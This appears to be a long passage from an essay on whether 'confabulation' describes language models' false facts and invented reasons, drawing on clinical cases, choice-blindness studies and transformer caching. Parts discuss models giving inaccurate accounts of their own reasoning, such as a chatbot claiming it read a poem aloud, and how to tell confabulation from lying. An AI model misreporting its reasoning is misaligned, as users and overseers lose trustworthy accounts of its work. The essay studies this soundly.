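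Bortolotti and Cox also object to the "should know" part of Hirstein's definition. In a discussion of *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti says that they apply to it an epistemic version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If brain damage makes it impossible for the retired man to notice that his claim is ill-grounded, it seems wrong to say that he should have noticed. Similarly, if nothing in a chatbot's network distinguishes the imaginary article from a real one, "should know" can only mean that its makers should have built it differently or that its users should have checked.

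Sarah Robins aims more narrowly to separate confabulation from other errors of memory. In the definition Pantsar and Fabry quote from her, a person confabulates when an event they seem to remember has no relation to anything in their past, or resembles something in it only by coincidence. This defines confabulation by its cause, but the cause lies in the history of one apparent memory, so a person with a healthy brain can confabulate too. The definition requires a capacity to remember one's own past but not a separate explainer. Read strictly, it may even exclude some patients. A man in hospital who says he went to work yesterday could be drawing on thousands of real working days, and his story would then have some relation to his past.

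*Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure* replies to Robins that an apparent memory can fail all her tests for genuine remembering and still not be a confabulation. It is a confabulation only if the person or their memory system has also failed in some way. This puts a fault back into the definition, though a momentary lapse might be enough.

Robins also thinks that false memories of this kind have little in common with false explanations. One of her reasons is that a person can learn from a psychology book what influenced her choice and then explain the choice correctly. If she has lost the memory of a party, though, watching a video of it only teaches her about the party again and doesn't bring the memory back. This matters for testing models, because a correct explanation doesn't prove that the explainer had access to the generator. The explainer may have learned it from another source.

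### Healthy people who give false reasons

Healthy people can be led to invent both facts and reasons. Hirstein reports that pressing someone for an answer after she has said she doesn't remember can produce false memories. He also mentions people who carry out a hypnotist's suggestion and then give some other reason for what they did. Similarly, when researchers stimulate a patient's cortex so that her arm moves, she may say that she felt like stretching it.

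Bortolotti's shoppers Sylvia and Roberto are based on a real experiment. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs received about 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. People explained their choices by things like the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

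In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions, including one that asked them to name a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean" and "moon" to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, students gave the intended answer 20 per cent of the time on average after learning the related pair, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. When asked why they had named Tide, they tended to say that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

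These results show that groups of people overlook a real influence, but they don't show which individuals gave a false reason. If position had no effect, about 25 per cent of shoppers would still have taken the pair on the right, so many of the 40 per cent who took it might have done so anyway. Some may have been Sylvias, who chose it because they thought it looked better. Position might even have made that pair look better to shoppers, in which case "it looked better" would be a true but incomplete reason. The same difficulty arises with Tide, since a student whose mother used it might have named it without prompting.

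Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of these trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

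Here the experimenter knew which face the person had picked. One man who received the wrong photograph explained that he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any, so that can't have been why he chose her. Other explanations were less revealing, because a remark about a nice face could apply to either woman. A few people described the face they had originally chosen while holding the other one, which suggests that they retained some information about their real choice. Some of these participants may have been reporting their real reasons without noticing the switch, so the share of undetected swaps doesn't measure how many reasons were invented.

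Hirstein's definition requires confidence, so it matters how sure people are of such explanations. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, argue that people typically have little confidence in the reasons they confabulate. If so, many cases in healthy people don't meet Hirstein's last condition. The choice-blindness results suggest otherwise, since raters found explanations of swapped faces about as certain, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. But the raters were judging how people sounded, and someone can sound sure while having doubts.

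Claire Petitmengin and colleagues challenged the conclusion that people have no access to their decisions. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), they repeated the choice-blindness procedure, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. Participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of these cases. The researchers agreed with Nisbett and Wilson that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but argued that we can become aware of it if someone guides our attention.

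Their result shows at least that choice blindness isn't fixed. It is weaker evidence that people can find their true reasons. A person can notice a swap just by remembering which face she chose, and a long interview about the choice gives her more opportunity to remember it. She could detect every swap and still be wrong about what had attracted her.

### Does one brain settle the matter?

These experiments are an argument against the one-network objection. A shopper who chose stockings because of their position and then said she liked the knit produced both the choice and the false reason with one undamaged brain. She confabulated even though her brain is physically one thing, so being one network can't rule out confabulation in a model either.

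A defender of the objection can answer that one brain may contain several systems. The shopper's brain is intact, but the process that compares stockings might still pass no information about their position to the process that talks about them. She would then be like P.S. in function, though not in anatomy. On this view, the objection is that people have a functionally separate explainer and models do not.

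Nisbett and Wilson had some evidence for a separation of this kind. They described several of their experiments to people who hadn't taken part and asked what would have influenced the participants. These outsiders tended to name the same influences as the participants. The outsiders can't have had access to how the participants decided, so the participants may not have used such access either. Both groups could have relied on common beliefs about why people choose things.

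But the same false reason could arise in other ways. Perhaps the shopper's brain kept no record that position had mattered, so a separate explainer would have had nothing to reach, and a single system without that record would have made the same mistake. Or perhaps she could have recovered something about her choice but didn't try, which is how Petitmengin and colleagues would see it. The Spanish researchers similarly proposed that confabulating patients' later monitoring was intact but not triggered. We can't tell from the experiments with healthy people which of these explanations is right, and only one requires a separate explainer.

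The one-brain argument therefore defeats the crude version of the objection, which infers that a model can't confabulate because it is a single physical network. It doesn't show that any model does confabulate. Someone who defines confabulation only by its cause can still require the generator and explainer to be functionally separate, but can't rule out that separation because the model is one network, just as having one brain doesn't rule it out in a person. Someone who defines confabulation epistemically has less to prove, because an ill-grounded reason counts as confabulation whether the explainer was cut off, had no record to consult, or failed to consult the record it had.

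### The dispute over the word

People who favour "confabulation" for models mostly have invented facts in mind. The definition Smith and colleagues propose covers incorrect narrative details that whoever produces them doesn't recognise as mistaken at the time. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, prefers the word to "hallucination" because a model fills gaps creatively, as a patient's brain does. That comparison relies on the gap-filling theory, which Dalla Barba and La Corte dispute.

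In *Confabulation*, Sui and colleagues list the reasons people give for preferring the word "confabulation". It doesn't suggest that models have sensory experiences, it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and it doesn't imply malice. It also applies to healthy people, whose ordinary memories are partly reconstructions. Only this last reason, which the experiments above support, is relevant to the one-network objection.

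Sui and colleagues also give their own definition of confabulation as an impulse to arrange the available information into a consistent story, even when there isn't enough of it. To test whether false statements have this character, they trained a text classifier to rate how story-like a passage is, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of conversational replies. The averages were as follows.

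| Collection | Who wrote the false replies | False replies | True replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

False replies were more story-like in all three collections. However, people wrote the replies in FaithDial, and the gap was smallest in the only collection whose false replies all came from a chatbot. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was very weak. These results concern how false replies read, so they can't show whether anything checked the replies. The definition is also about style, so a model's architecture makes no difference to it.

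Pantsar and Fabry treat "confabulation" as a metaphor. They say a metaphor helps us understand something new by comparing it with something we know better. It can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say how their features correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear. They think "confabulation" fails because it is unclear and because chatbots are too unlike people.

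They discuss only factual mistakes, but their complaint about clarity would apply equally to invented reasons. A writer can answer it, though, by choosing a definition. They themselves say that restricting "confabulation" to false memories would remove the problem of its many meanings. They reject that restriction only because chatbots have no personal past, and they don't consider restricting the word to false explanations of one's own answers.

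The argument from the missing past applies only to invented facts, and it depends on the mnemonic concept of confabulation. It is a good reason not to compare a chatbot's imaginary article with Henry's four months of marriage as if both were failures of autobiographical memory. The argument does not apply under an epistemic definition, which covers false claims about a paralysed arm as well as about the past.

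Their remaining argument, that people confabulate partly to make sense of their lives and chatbots show no sign of doing so, does apply to invented reasons. Bortolotti and Cox also suggest that confabulation may help people build or preserve a sense of self. But they present this as a possible benefit, which need not be part of what the word means. The shoppers explained their choice of stockings because a researcher asked them to. Some may also have wanted to make sense of themselves, but we can say they were wrong about why they chose without knowing whether they had that motive.

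The abstract of the 2026 version of Pantsar and Fabry's paper, published in *Synthese*, names only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as popular metaphors and no longer lists "confabulating". Other writers still use the word. De Boer and colleagues claim a likeness only in observable behaviour, which partly answers the objection that chatbots are unlike people.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* avoids the question of metaphor by defining its terms so that outputs can satisfy them. An explanation is "grounded", for example, if the cause it names matches the changes that researchers can measure. When models chose settings for a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, their choices worked more often than their explanations were grounded, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned the settings for training other networks, their explanations were grounded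 more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. A single network's answers can therefore be better or worse than its explanations. But these explanations were about why a setting would work, and a model, like Sylvia, could be wrong about that and still have chosen the setting for the reason it gave.

Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call chatbot mistakes "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These words work well for the imaginary article, since a reader mainly needs to know that it doesn't exist. They work less well for the chatbot's story that it chose the study with the largest sample. "Wrong" could mean that the sample wasn't the largest or that the chatbot never compared any samples, and only in the second case would the chatbot have invented its reason.

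## Does one network mean one process?

To find out whether the chatbot invented its story about the largest sample, we need to know what information was available to the network when it produced that story. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* writes each step of a language model as fᵢ = F(xᵢ), where F is the forward pass and xᵢ is the text so far. F never changes, but the text does, and determines which of many possible routes the calculation takes through the network.

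A pocket calculator uses the same circuits to add up a grocery bill and then a phone bill, but nothing from the first sum enters the second unless someone types the total in. Similarly, a language model could use the same weights for an answer and its explanation without sharing any computation between them. They share a computation only if the explanation uses results that the network worked out while producing the answer. A calculator clears such results, but the software that runs a language model saves some of them.

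### What happens when the user asks why

Most language models are *transformers*, networks in which tokens exchange information through *attention*. In every layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better an earlier token's key matches, the more of its value goes into the new description of the current token. The share that token i takes from token j is

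softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), for j ≤ i,

where d is the length of each list and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The condition j ≤ i means that a token takes information only from itself and from earlier tokens. Researchers call this *causal* attention.

In the lighthouse example, the steps are as follows.

1. The software runs the network over the user's request. It saves the keys and values that every layer computes for every token. These saved numbers are the *attention cache*.
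2. At the last token of the request, the final layer gives the probabilities for the next token, and the software draws the first token of the answer.
3. The network processes that token, using the saved keys and values, and the software adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. This repeats until the answer is complete.
4. The user asks how the chatbot chose the article. The network processes the question in the same way, and the cache grows again.
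5. The network produces the explanation, one forward pass per token. Each pass can use the keys and values from the request, the answer, the question and whatever part of the explanation already exists.

The network's *answer-time states* are the activations it computed while producing the answer, in steps 2 and 3. Most of them are gone by step 5. For example, the software doesn't save the queries or the many intermediate numbers that each layer computes after attention. It does save the keys and values, which depend on much of the processing that led to the answer.

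So the explanation can draw on the words of the conversation and on the cache. It can also draw on the weights alone, which training has adjusted to predict, among other things, how people explain their choices. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model replied that it had read the poem aloud several times. This never happened, so the cache can't have held a record of it. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating how people describe their writing.

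The first words of an explanation also affect the rest of it. Once the software has drawn "I compared several", every later pass has to continue a sentence about comparing. If the chatbot never compared any studies, an unlucky early draw could lead later passes to complete a false story.

### How much can the cache hold?

We can count exactly how much room the cache provides in Llama 3 8B because its design is published. Meta released the model, which has about 8 billion weights, in April 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can convey at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits.

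The model has 32 layers and describes each token with 4,096 numbers, which it divides among 32 attention *heads*, parallel copies of the attention procedure. Each head therefore works with lists of 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. To save memory, the 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Meta's example code loads the model with 16-bit numbers. If the cache uses the same format, the entry for one token takes up

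2 (a key and a value) × 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 16 bits = 1,048,576 bits.

| | One token | A title of twelve tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | about 17 bits | about 204 bits |
| Its entry in the cache | 1,048,576 bits | 12,582,912 bits |

The cache entry can hold about 62,000 times as much information as the token. When the network explains its answer, it therefore has more to work from than a stranger reading the transcript, who has only the words. Nothing in the network's design cuts the explanation off from the answer the way surgery cut P.S.'s speech off from the snowy scene.

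But these figures measure capacity and are no evidence that a model uses it. They also overstate what the cache could contribute. The network computes the keys and values in the lowest layer before it has looked at any other token, so they depend only on the token and its position. One thirty-second of the entry therefore adds nothing to the text itself. In each layer the entry holds 2,048 numbers, half as many as the network's description of the token at that point, so it can't be a complete copy. Each head then combines the entries into a single weighted average of 128 numbers, so a later pass receives only 4,096 numbers per layer for all the earlier text together.

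The million bits also add no new information, in one sense, because the weights and the text up to that token almost entirely determine the entry. Someone with a copy of the model and the transcript could calculate every number in it. The cache adds the results of computation already done on the words. Anyone can read "sleep loss among lighthouse keepers" in the transcript, but only the cache contains what this network computed from those words when it produced a title.

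Whether models use any of this when they explain themselves is an empirical question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered only the cached numbers from an earlier turn, keeping the text the same, and found that a model's later answers changed. The cache can therefore carry information that isn't in the text. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on models' privileged access to their own states mixed.

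### Results that arrive too late

An answer-time state can be in the cache and still be of little use, because each layer of a later pass can access only the keys and values from the same layer of earlier passes. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the two routes by which information can pass from one token to a later one. Attention carries the result of layer ℓ into layer ℓ + 1 of the later pass, and from there it can only move up. The sampled token enters the next pass at the lowest layer but carries at most about 17 bits.

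Suppose that layer 6 of a 32-layer model determines which topic the user is asking about. A later pass can read this result in layer 7 and has 26 layers in which to use it. If layer 30 determines which of two journals to name, a later pass can't read that result until layer 31 and has only two layers in which to use it. The output of layer 32 never enters the cache. It determines the probabilities for the next token, and the software saves only the token it draws from them.

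Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give an example of what can go wrong. In 2025 they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether he should wear boots or sandals there. The model gave advice for a river bank. When they then asked whether Fred was likely to find a cash machine at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely, without remarking on the change of meaning.

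Mozer and colleagues explain this with an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. In the lower layers, the network's representation of "bank" mixed both meanings, and the river meaning became dominant only in deeper layers. When the network processed later words, its lower layers could not use this result and could already have connected "bank" with "cash machine". Mozer and colleagues note that newer models are much less likely to make this mistake, but they regard the underlying limit as part of the basic design.

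An explanation faces the same difficulty. To report why it gave an answer, the network would have to pick up the relevant state, connect it with the user's question and turn it into words, all of which takes layers. Other things being equal, a cause settled in early layers should be easier to report than one settled in late layers. If the imaginary article's title was selected by a narrow margin in the last few layers, an explanation is most likely to miss that kind of cause.

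*T^2MLR* (2026) points out that the network can get around the problem either by working out the result again through the same layers or by relying on the token that the result produced. Working out the result again is different from looking it up, because by the time the user asks why, the text also contains the answer and the new question, and the network may reach a different result. If it reaches the same result, its explanation may be correct, but only because it has made the same judgement twice.

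A single token carries little information, but a sentence of written reasoning can carry a result from the upper layers back to the bottom of the network piece by piece, where every layer can then use it. Mozer and colleagues see this as the usual remedy for the depth limit, though they call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. A post hoc explanation can work in the same way if its first few words express something the network picked up from the upper layers, because later passes can build on those words. But later passes can build on wrong words just as easily.

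Tirosh and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment on questions that require two steps, such as where the author of *Dracula* was born. Models sometimes failed because they identified the author too late, with too few layers left to find the birthplace. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of these failures. In the corrected cases, the network already had the information it needed, but in too late a layer to use it.

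The depth limit applies to the standard transformer, but a single network can be built without it. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) describes one such network, in which every layer has immediate access to all the results from earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues feed each pass the probabilities of up to 1,024 candidates for the previous token, as well as the token the software drew. They tested tiny two-layer models on tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. A standard transformer did no better than chance from 12 shuffles on, even with eight times as much training. The best version with feedback was 96 per cent accurate after 32 shuffles, although it had trained on no more than 16.

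They tested language and reasoning tasks, not explanations. But a model of this kind would have a record, at the bottom of the network, of which other words it had nearly produced. Standard transformers lack such a record because of how developers train them. The blog post *information flow in transformers* points out that training is fast because the network can process all the tokens of a text at once, one layer after another. If the lowest layer needed the top layer's results from the previous token, it would have to wait for them. So whether a result from the top layers can reach the explanation depends on how the layers connect, and the phrase "one network" doesn't specify that.

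### When chance is part of the reason

Some of the causes of an answer lie outside the network. Suppose the network gave "Maritime" a probability of 40 per cent as the first word of the journal's name and "Sleep" 35 per cent, and the software drew "Sleep". The network's states can explain why both words were likely, but not why the software drew "Sleep", because that depended on a random number. A complete explanation would have to include chance, and the chatbot's story about the largest sample doesn't allow for it.

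Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called the *temperature*. If the network gives token i a score zᵢ, the software draws it with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), where T is the temperature. When the choice is between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 66 per cent at T = 1.5. As T approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so chance plays no part in the answer.

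Comșa and Shanahan asked an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model estimated that it was relatively low, citing its consistent and focused responses. At 1.5, it denied having a temperature setting. Comșa and Shanahan regard the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the model's text, which in turn affected the estimate.

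*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that an internal state must influence the report without going through the words the model has already produced. No report about temperature could meet this condition in a standard transformer, because the software applies temperature after the last layer has finished, so it can affect later passes only through the tokens drawn. The model can therefore estimate its temperature only from the text, as any other reader could, whereas most other causes of the answer leave something in the cache.

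### The same text in the same model

Software often discards the cache, for instance when a user leaves a conversation for a week. If the software later runs the same weights over the same transcript, the network computes the same keys and values again, apart from small differences that can come from rounding or from adding numbers in a different order. *Information flow in transformers* explains that processing a text word by word and processing it all at once are the same calculation. Causal attention guarantees this because later tokens cannot alter the states of earlier ones.

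A model can recover the states it cached while answering by processing the complete transcript again, whereas a patient can't recover a lost memory by reading a transcript of what he said. The model's transcript must include any developer instructions hidden from the user and any reasoning the model wrote before the answer. If someone copies only the answer into a new conversation, the network computes different states for it because the earlier text is different.

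The keys and values for a token don't depend on how the token got there. A developer could delete the chatbot's chosen article, type in the title of a different one and ask the chatbot why it had chosen that. The network would compute the same states for the new title as if the software had drawn it. These states might reflect that the title was improbable, but they don't record who supplied it. The chatbot would then be in a similar position to the people in the choice-blindness experiment, whom the researchers asked to explain a choice they hadn't made.

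A different model that reads the same transcript computes its own states with its own weights, rather than recovering the original ones. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses this difference as a test. It compares a model's judgement of the temperature at which its own sentence was produced with the judgement of another model given the same prompt and sentence. If the original model has access to something beyond the text, it should judge the temperature more accurately.

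*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to describe internal states and found that models described their own states better than those of other models. The paper argues that this follows from the design, because a model already works with its own kind of internal numbers, while another model would first have to learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage doesn't show that the model has a special way of examining itself. That is a reasonable objection to the word "introspection", but the explanation depends on a model's own states being more readily available to it than another model's are, which is what matters for the one-network objection.

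### Does causal attention rule out reflection?

Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, argues that transformers must confabulate because of the order in which they work. On his account, a language model commits to each token as soon as it produces it. The model can't check the token against the truth beforehand or revise it afterwards, and nobody else can reject it before it becomes part of the text. Borrill concludes that the root cause of false statements is an architecture with no reflection, not training. He calls the parallel between models and patients with Korsakoff's amnesia "formal".

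He is right that once the software has drawn a token, later passes can't remove it or change its entry in the cache. But the model can still reject an earlier claim and write a correction after it, because every later pass has access to the earlier words and the states that go with them. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, it can discard a false title in the reasoning and leave it out of the answer.

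The architecture also doesn't rule out a check before the software picks a token. The network runs through all its layers first, and a later layer could lower the probability of a title that an earlier layer had made likely. Such a check couldn't compare the title with the journal's contents unless the model had a search tool. But a person trying to remember a title can't make that comparison either, and the filter that Schnider describes sorts memories without checking them against the outside world.

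Borrill says that slow, deliberate thinking has a reflecting phase, because people can hold several possibilities in mind, compare them with the evidence and revise a conclusion. But this thinking also moves forward in time, and people can't undo their earlier thoughts. If comparing and revising is enough for reflection in people, the fact that a model produces its tokens in order doesn't show that it lacks reflection. Borrill argues that written reasoning doesn't give a model reflection, because the model commits to each step before the next begins, but a mathematician working on paper does the same.

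Borrill's argument from causal attention also can't by itself explain why the chatbot sometimes names a real article and sometimes an imaginary one, because causal attention operates in both cases. He traces Korsakoff confabulation to hippocampal damage that prevents patients from storing new memories, but most of the clinical theories place the decisive fault elsewhere.

Causal attention limits where a model can check its answers, but it doesn't show that models do check them. A check has to take place either in the layers before a token is drawn or in later passes, and a later pass can correct earlier text only by adding to it. In the triangle example from Barez and colleagues, the model wrote 16 and then continued with 13 without mentioning the change, so even a correction can happen without any visible sign of reflection.

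### When the service breaks the connection

So far we have assumed that the software keeps the whole transcript and sends the question "why?" to the model that gave the answer. A developer can change either behavior without changing the model's weights.

Some chat services delete the reasoning a model wrote before its answer when the user sends the next message. In a guessing game, this could delete the number the model chose. Mozer and colleagues played such a game with Gemini 3, asking it to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply to each guess with "higher" or "lower". The version that reasons before it answers chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly replied "lower" to a first guess of 60. When the next guess was 42, it replied "lower" again. According to Mozer and colleagues, the number was still part of the model's input at that point, so the model could have looked it up but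 did not.

Now suppose the service had deleted the reasoning after the first reply and processed the remaining transcript from scratch. The network would have computed new states for the word "lower" from a text in which no number had been chosen, so 42 would be in neither the words nor the cache. If the user asked why the model had said "lower" to 60, the model might reply that its number was 35, and it would have no way to discover that this was false. P.S.'s right hemisphere still held the snowy scene, but here no part of the system would hold the true reason unless the developer had kept a log.

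The result would be different if the service deleted the reasoning text but kept the old cache entries for the reply. The network computed those entries while 42 was in the text, so they could still contain some trace of it. Users can't tell these cases apart, because the conversation on their screen looks the same.

Other services show users a summary written by a second model instead of the reasoning itself. This second model is literally a separate explainer, with its own weights and states, and it shares only the text of the reasoning with the model that gave the answer. Its summary can be wrong about that text. Even an accurate summary can't include what the first model never wrote down, and a tidy one may remove useful evidence. In the triangle example, a summary might give only 13 as the length of the third side, and the reader wouldn't see the unexplained jump from 16.

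A summary can also cause confusion later in a conversation. If the user asks the model what it meant by a phrase in the summary, but the service hasn't added the summary to the transcript, the model has to explain words it neither wrote nor received. A similar problem arises when a service passes a follow-up question to a different model. The new model can read the answer, but it doesn't have the states the original model had while answering and can't recreate them.

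Developers can change these arrangements in a routine software update, so we can't tell from a model's name which one applies. Two services could run identical weights, yet only one might give the model access to the reasoning behind an answer when it explains that answer.

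## What facts would show that the label fits?

The design of a model and its software limits what information can reach an explanation, but we also need to know what information did reach it. Someone who defines confabulation only by its lack of good grounds can skip this question, because a groundless claim is enough. It matters to anyone who wants the word to bring a clinical explanation with it, such as a failed monitor or an explainer without access to the generator. That explanation depends on some of these five conditions:

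1. Answering and explaining can fail independently of each other.
2. The explanation lacks *causal access* to what drove the answer. An explanation has causal access if it depends on the internal states that drove the answer, and not only on the visible text.
3. The model has a monitor that normally blocks unsupported claims.
4. The monitor failed on this occasion.
5. No internal representation of the claim as false steered the output. If one did, the model may have been lying.

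For an invented reason to count as confabulation, conditions 1, 2 and 5 must hold. P.S. appears to meet all three, since his left hand chose correctly and he sincerely gave a false reason for the choice because his speech system had no access to the snowy scene.

Invented facts call for conditions 3, 4 and 5. Henry meets all three if the monitoring theories are right about him.

These conditions add to the basic requirement that a statement be false or ungrounded. An explanation can be true even when the model lacks causal access to what it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model, but only because it was trained to.

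A simple monitor could satisfy condition 3. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The paper argues that such a rule could detect tampering reliably without the model representing its own states, so it wouldn't be introspection. But the rule could still be a monitor in the sense used here if it responded to unsupported claims and could stop them, since Schnider's reality filter doesn't reflect on memories either.

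It is harder to show that a monitor exists and failed. Suppose a chatbot receives ten requests for studies that don't exist, says nine times that it can't find one, and invents an article the tenth time. A monitor may have worked nine times and failed once, or "I can't find one" may have been the most probable reply in nine cases, without any process checking whether the study existed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find the process that blocks invented studies, show that it was inactive or overruled in the tenth case, and show that restoring it stops the chatbot from inventing the article.

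### Guesses, ignorance and lies

Conditions 1 and 3 describe how a model works in general, while the other three can differ from one statement to the next. Those three, together with how the speaker presents the claim, distinguish confabulation from similar phenomena.

| | Presented as known? | If about a fact: did a monitor fail? (4) | If about a reason: is causal access missing? (2) | Did a representation of the claim as false steer it? (5) |
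|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guess | No | No, the speaker registers the doubt | Usually | No |
| Ignorance, admitted | No claim | No | Yes | No |
| Ignorance, repeating a learned error | Yes | No, the claim fits what the speaker learned | Does not apply | No |
| Lie | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

The five conditions don't distinguish a confabulated reason from a guessed one. A shopper who says "maybe I liked the knit?" may know as little about her choice as one who gives that reason flatly, but she signals her doubt. So to explain why a chatbot presents an invented reason as known, we may need to ask about a monitor after all, as we did with P.S.'s certainty about the shed.

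Missing knowledge doesn't distinguish confabulation from ignorance, because amnesic patients who admit that they don't remember also lack the memory. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* associates confabulation with absent memory, as when someone asks a model about events after its training data ends, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes even though it has the relevant information. Some semantic illusions could be good candidates for a failed monitor, because the model had information to check its claim against.

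Condition 5 concerns what a representation does, since a model could represent an article as imaginary without using that information. Researchers could test this by editing the representation so that it marks the article as real. The edit should change what the model says if it named the article because the article was imaginary, and should make little difference if the representation played no part. Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that the model lied, because a lie also requires an aim to mislead, and the user might have asked for a fictional reference.

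### Can one network produce a double dissociation?

The classic neuropsychological test for whether two abilities depend on separate systems is a *double dissociation*, in which one patient has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another patient has the opposite pattern. One patient isn't enough. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates why with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both depend on the knee, because running demands more of it.

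*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients with opposite memory impairments. After surgery on both temporal lobes, one patient, HM, could repeat a string of six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After a head injury, another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. His case made it much harder to believe that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory.

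Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation even when answering and explaining depend on one system. For example, mild damage to that system might leave 90 per cent of a model's answers and 60 per cent of its explanations correct, while severe damage leaves 10 and 30 per cent. The mildly damaged model is better at answering than explaining, and the severely damaged one is better at explaining than answering. But the second model is worse than the first at both tasks, so the difference in the amount of damage is enough to explain the results. Davies reports that the psychologist Tim Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients on each task as well. One patient has to do better than the other at answering, and worse at explaining.

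To test condition 1, researchers would look for damage that makes a model's answers worse while it still reports correctly why it gave them, and for other damage that makes the reports worse while the answers stay good. Comparing two tasks in an undamaged model, as in the study of compiler settings and network training, gives weaker evidence because the tasks may just be hard in different ways.

A double dissociation would still not prove that the model has a separate explainer. Some patients have more trouble reading abstract words than concrete ones, and at least one has had the opposite problem. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut produced both problems by damaging an artificial network that read words aloud using their meanings. No component of the network served only one kind of word, so the usual inference from such patients, that the brain handles the two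 kinds separately, does not necessarily follow.

Its *feedforward* connections carried information from the letters towards a first approximation of the meaning, and its *recurrent* connections then refined that approximation. According to Davies, removing 20 per cent of the feedforward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the recurrent connections did more harm to concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feedforward ones.

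These two sets of connections have different functions and could be called modules for that reason, but neither is a module for abstract or concrete words, which is the kind a researcher would have inferred from the double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues also report that random damage to either set in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, though damage to each set usually produced one rather than the other.

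They repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with one group of units for letters and another for meanings. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times, and deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random to create 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only the deficit on concrete words. Since damage to the letter-to-meaning connections alone produced both deficits, those opposite deficits can't reflect two modules.

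*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve. With 100 copies of the network, a researcher could pick two extreme ones and present them as a striking pair. Davies agrees that a double dissociation can't prove that separate modules exist, but he thinks it can still favour the theory that best explains the whole pattern.

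Plaut showed that a single network can lose one ability and keep another. A language model could therefore fail independently at answering and explaining even though it is one network, which makes condition 1 easier to meet but less informative when met. Such failures wouldn't show that the model has a separate explainer, or that its explanation lacked access to any information. If damage always affected answers and explanations alike, that would count against condition 1, but only if the damage was selective enough to have separated them.

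Damaging a language model also puts it in a state its training never prepared it for. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such experiments as controlled stress tests of behaviour, which don't reveal what a component normally does by itself. Whether the label fits invented reasons depends mostly on condition 2.

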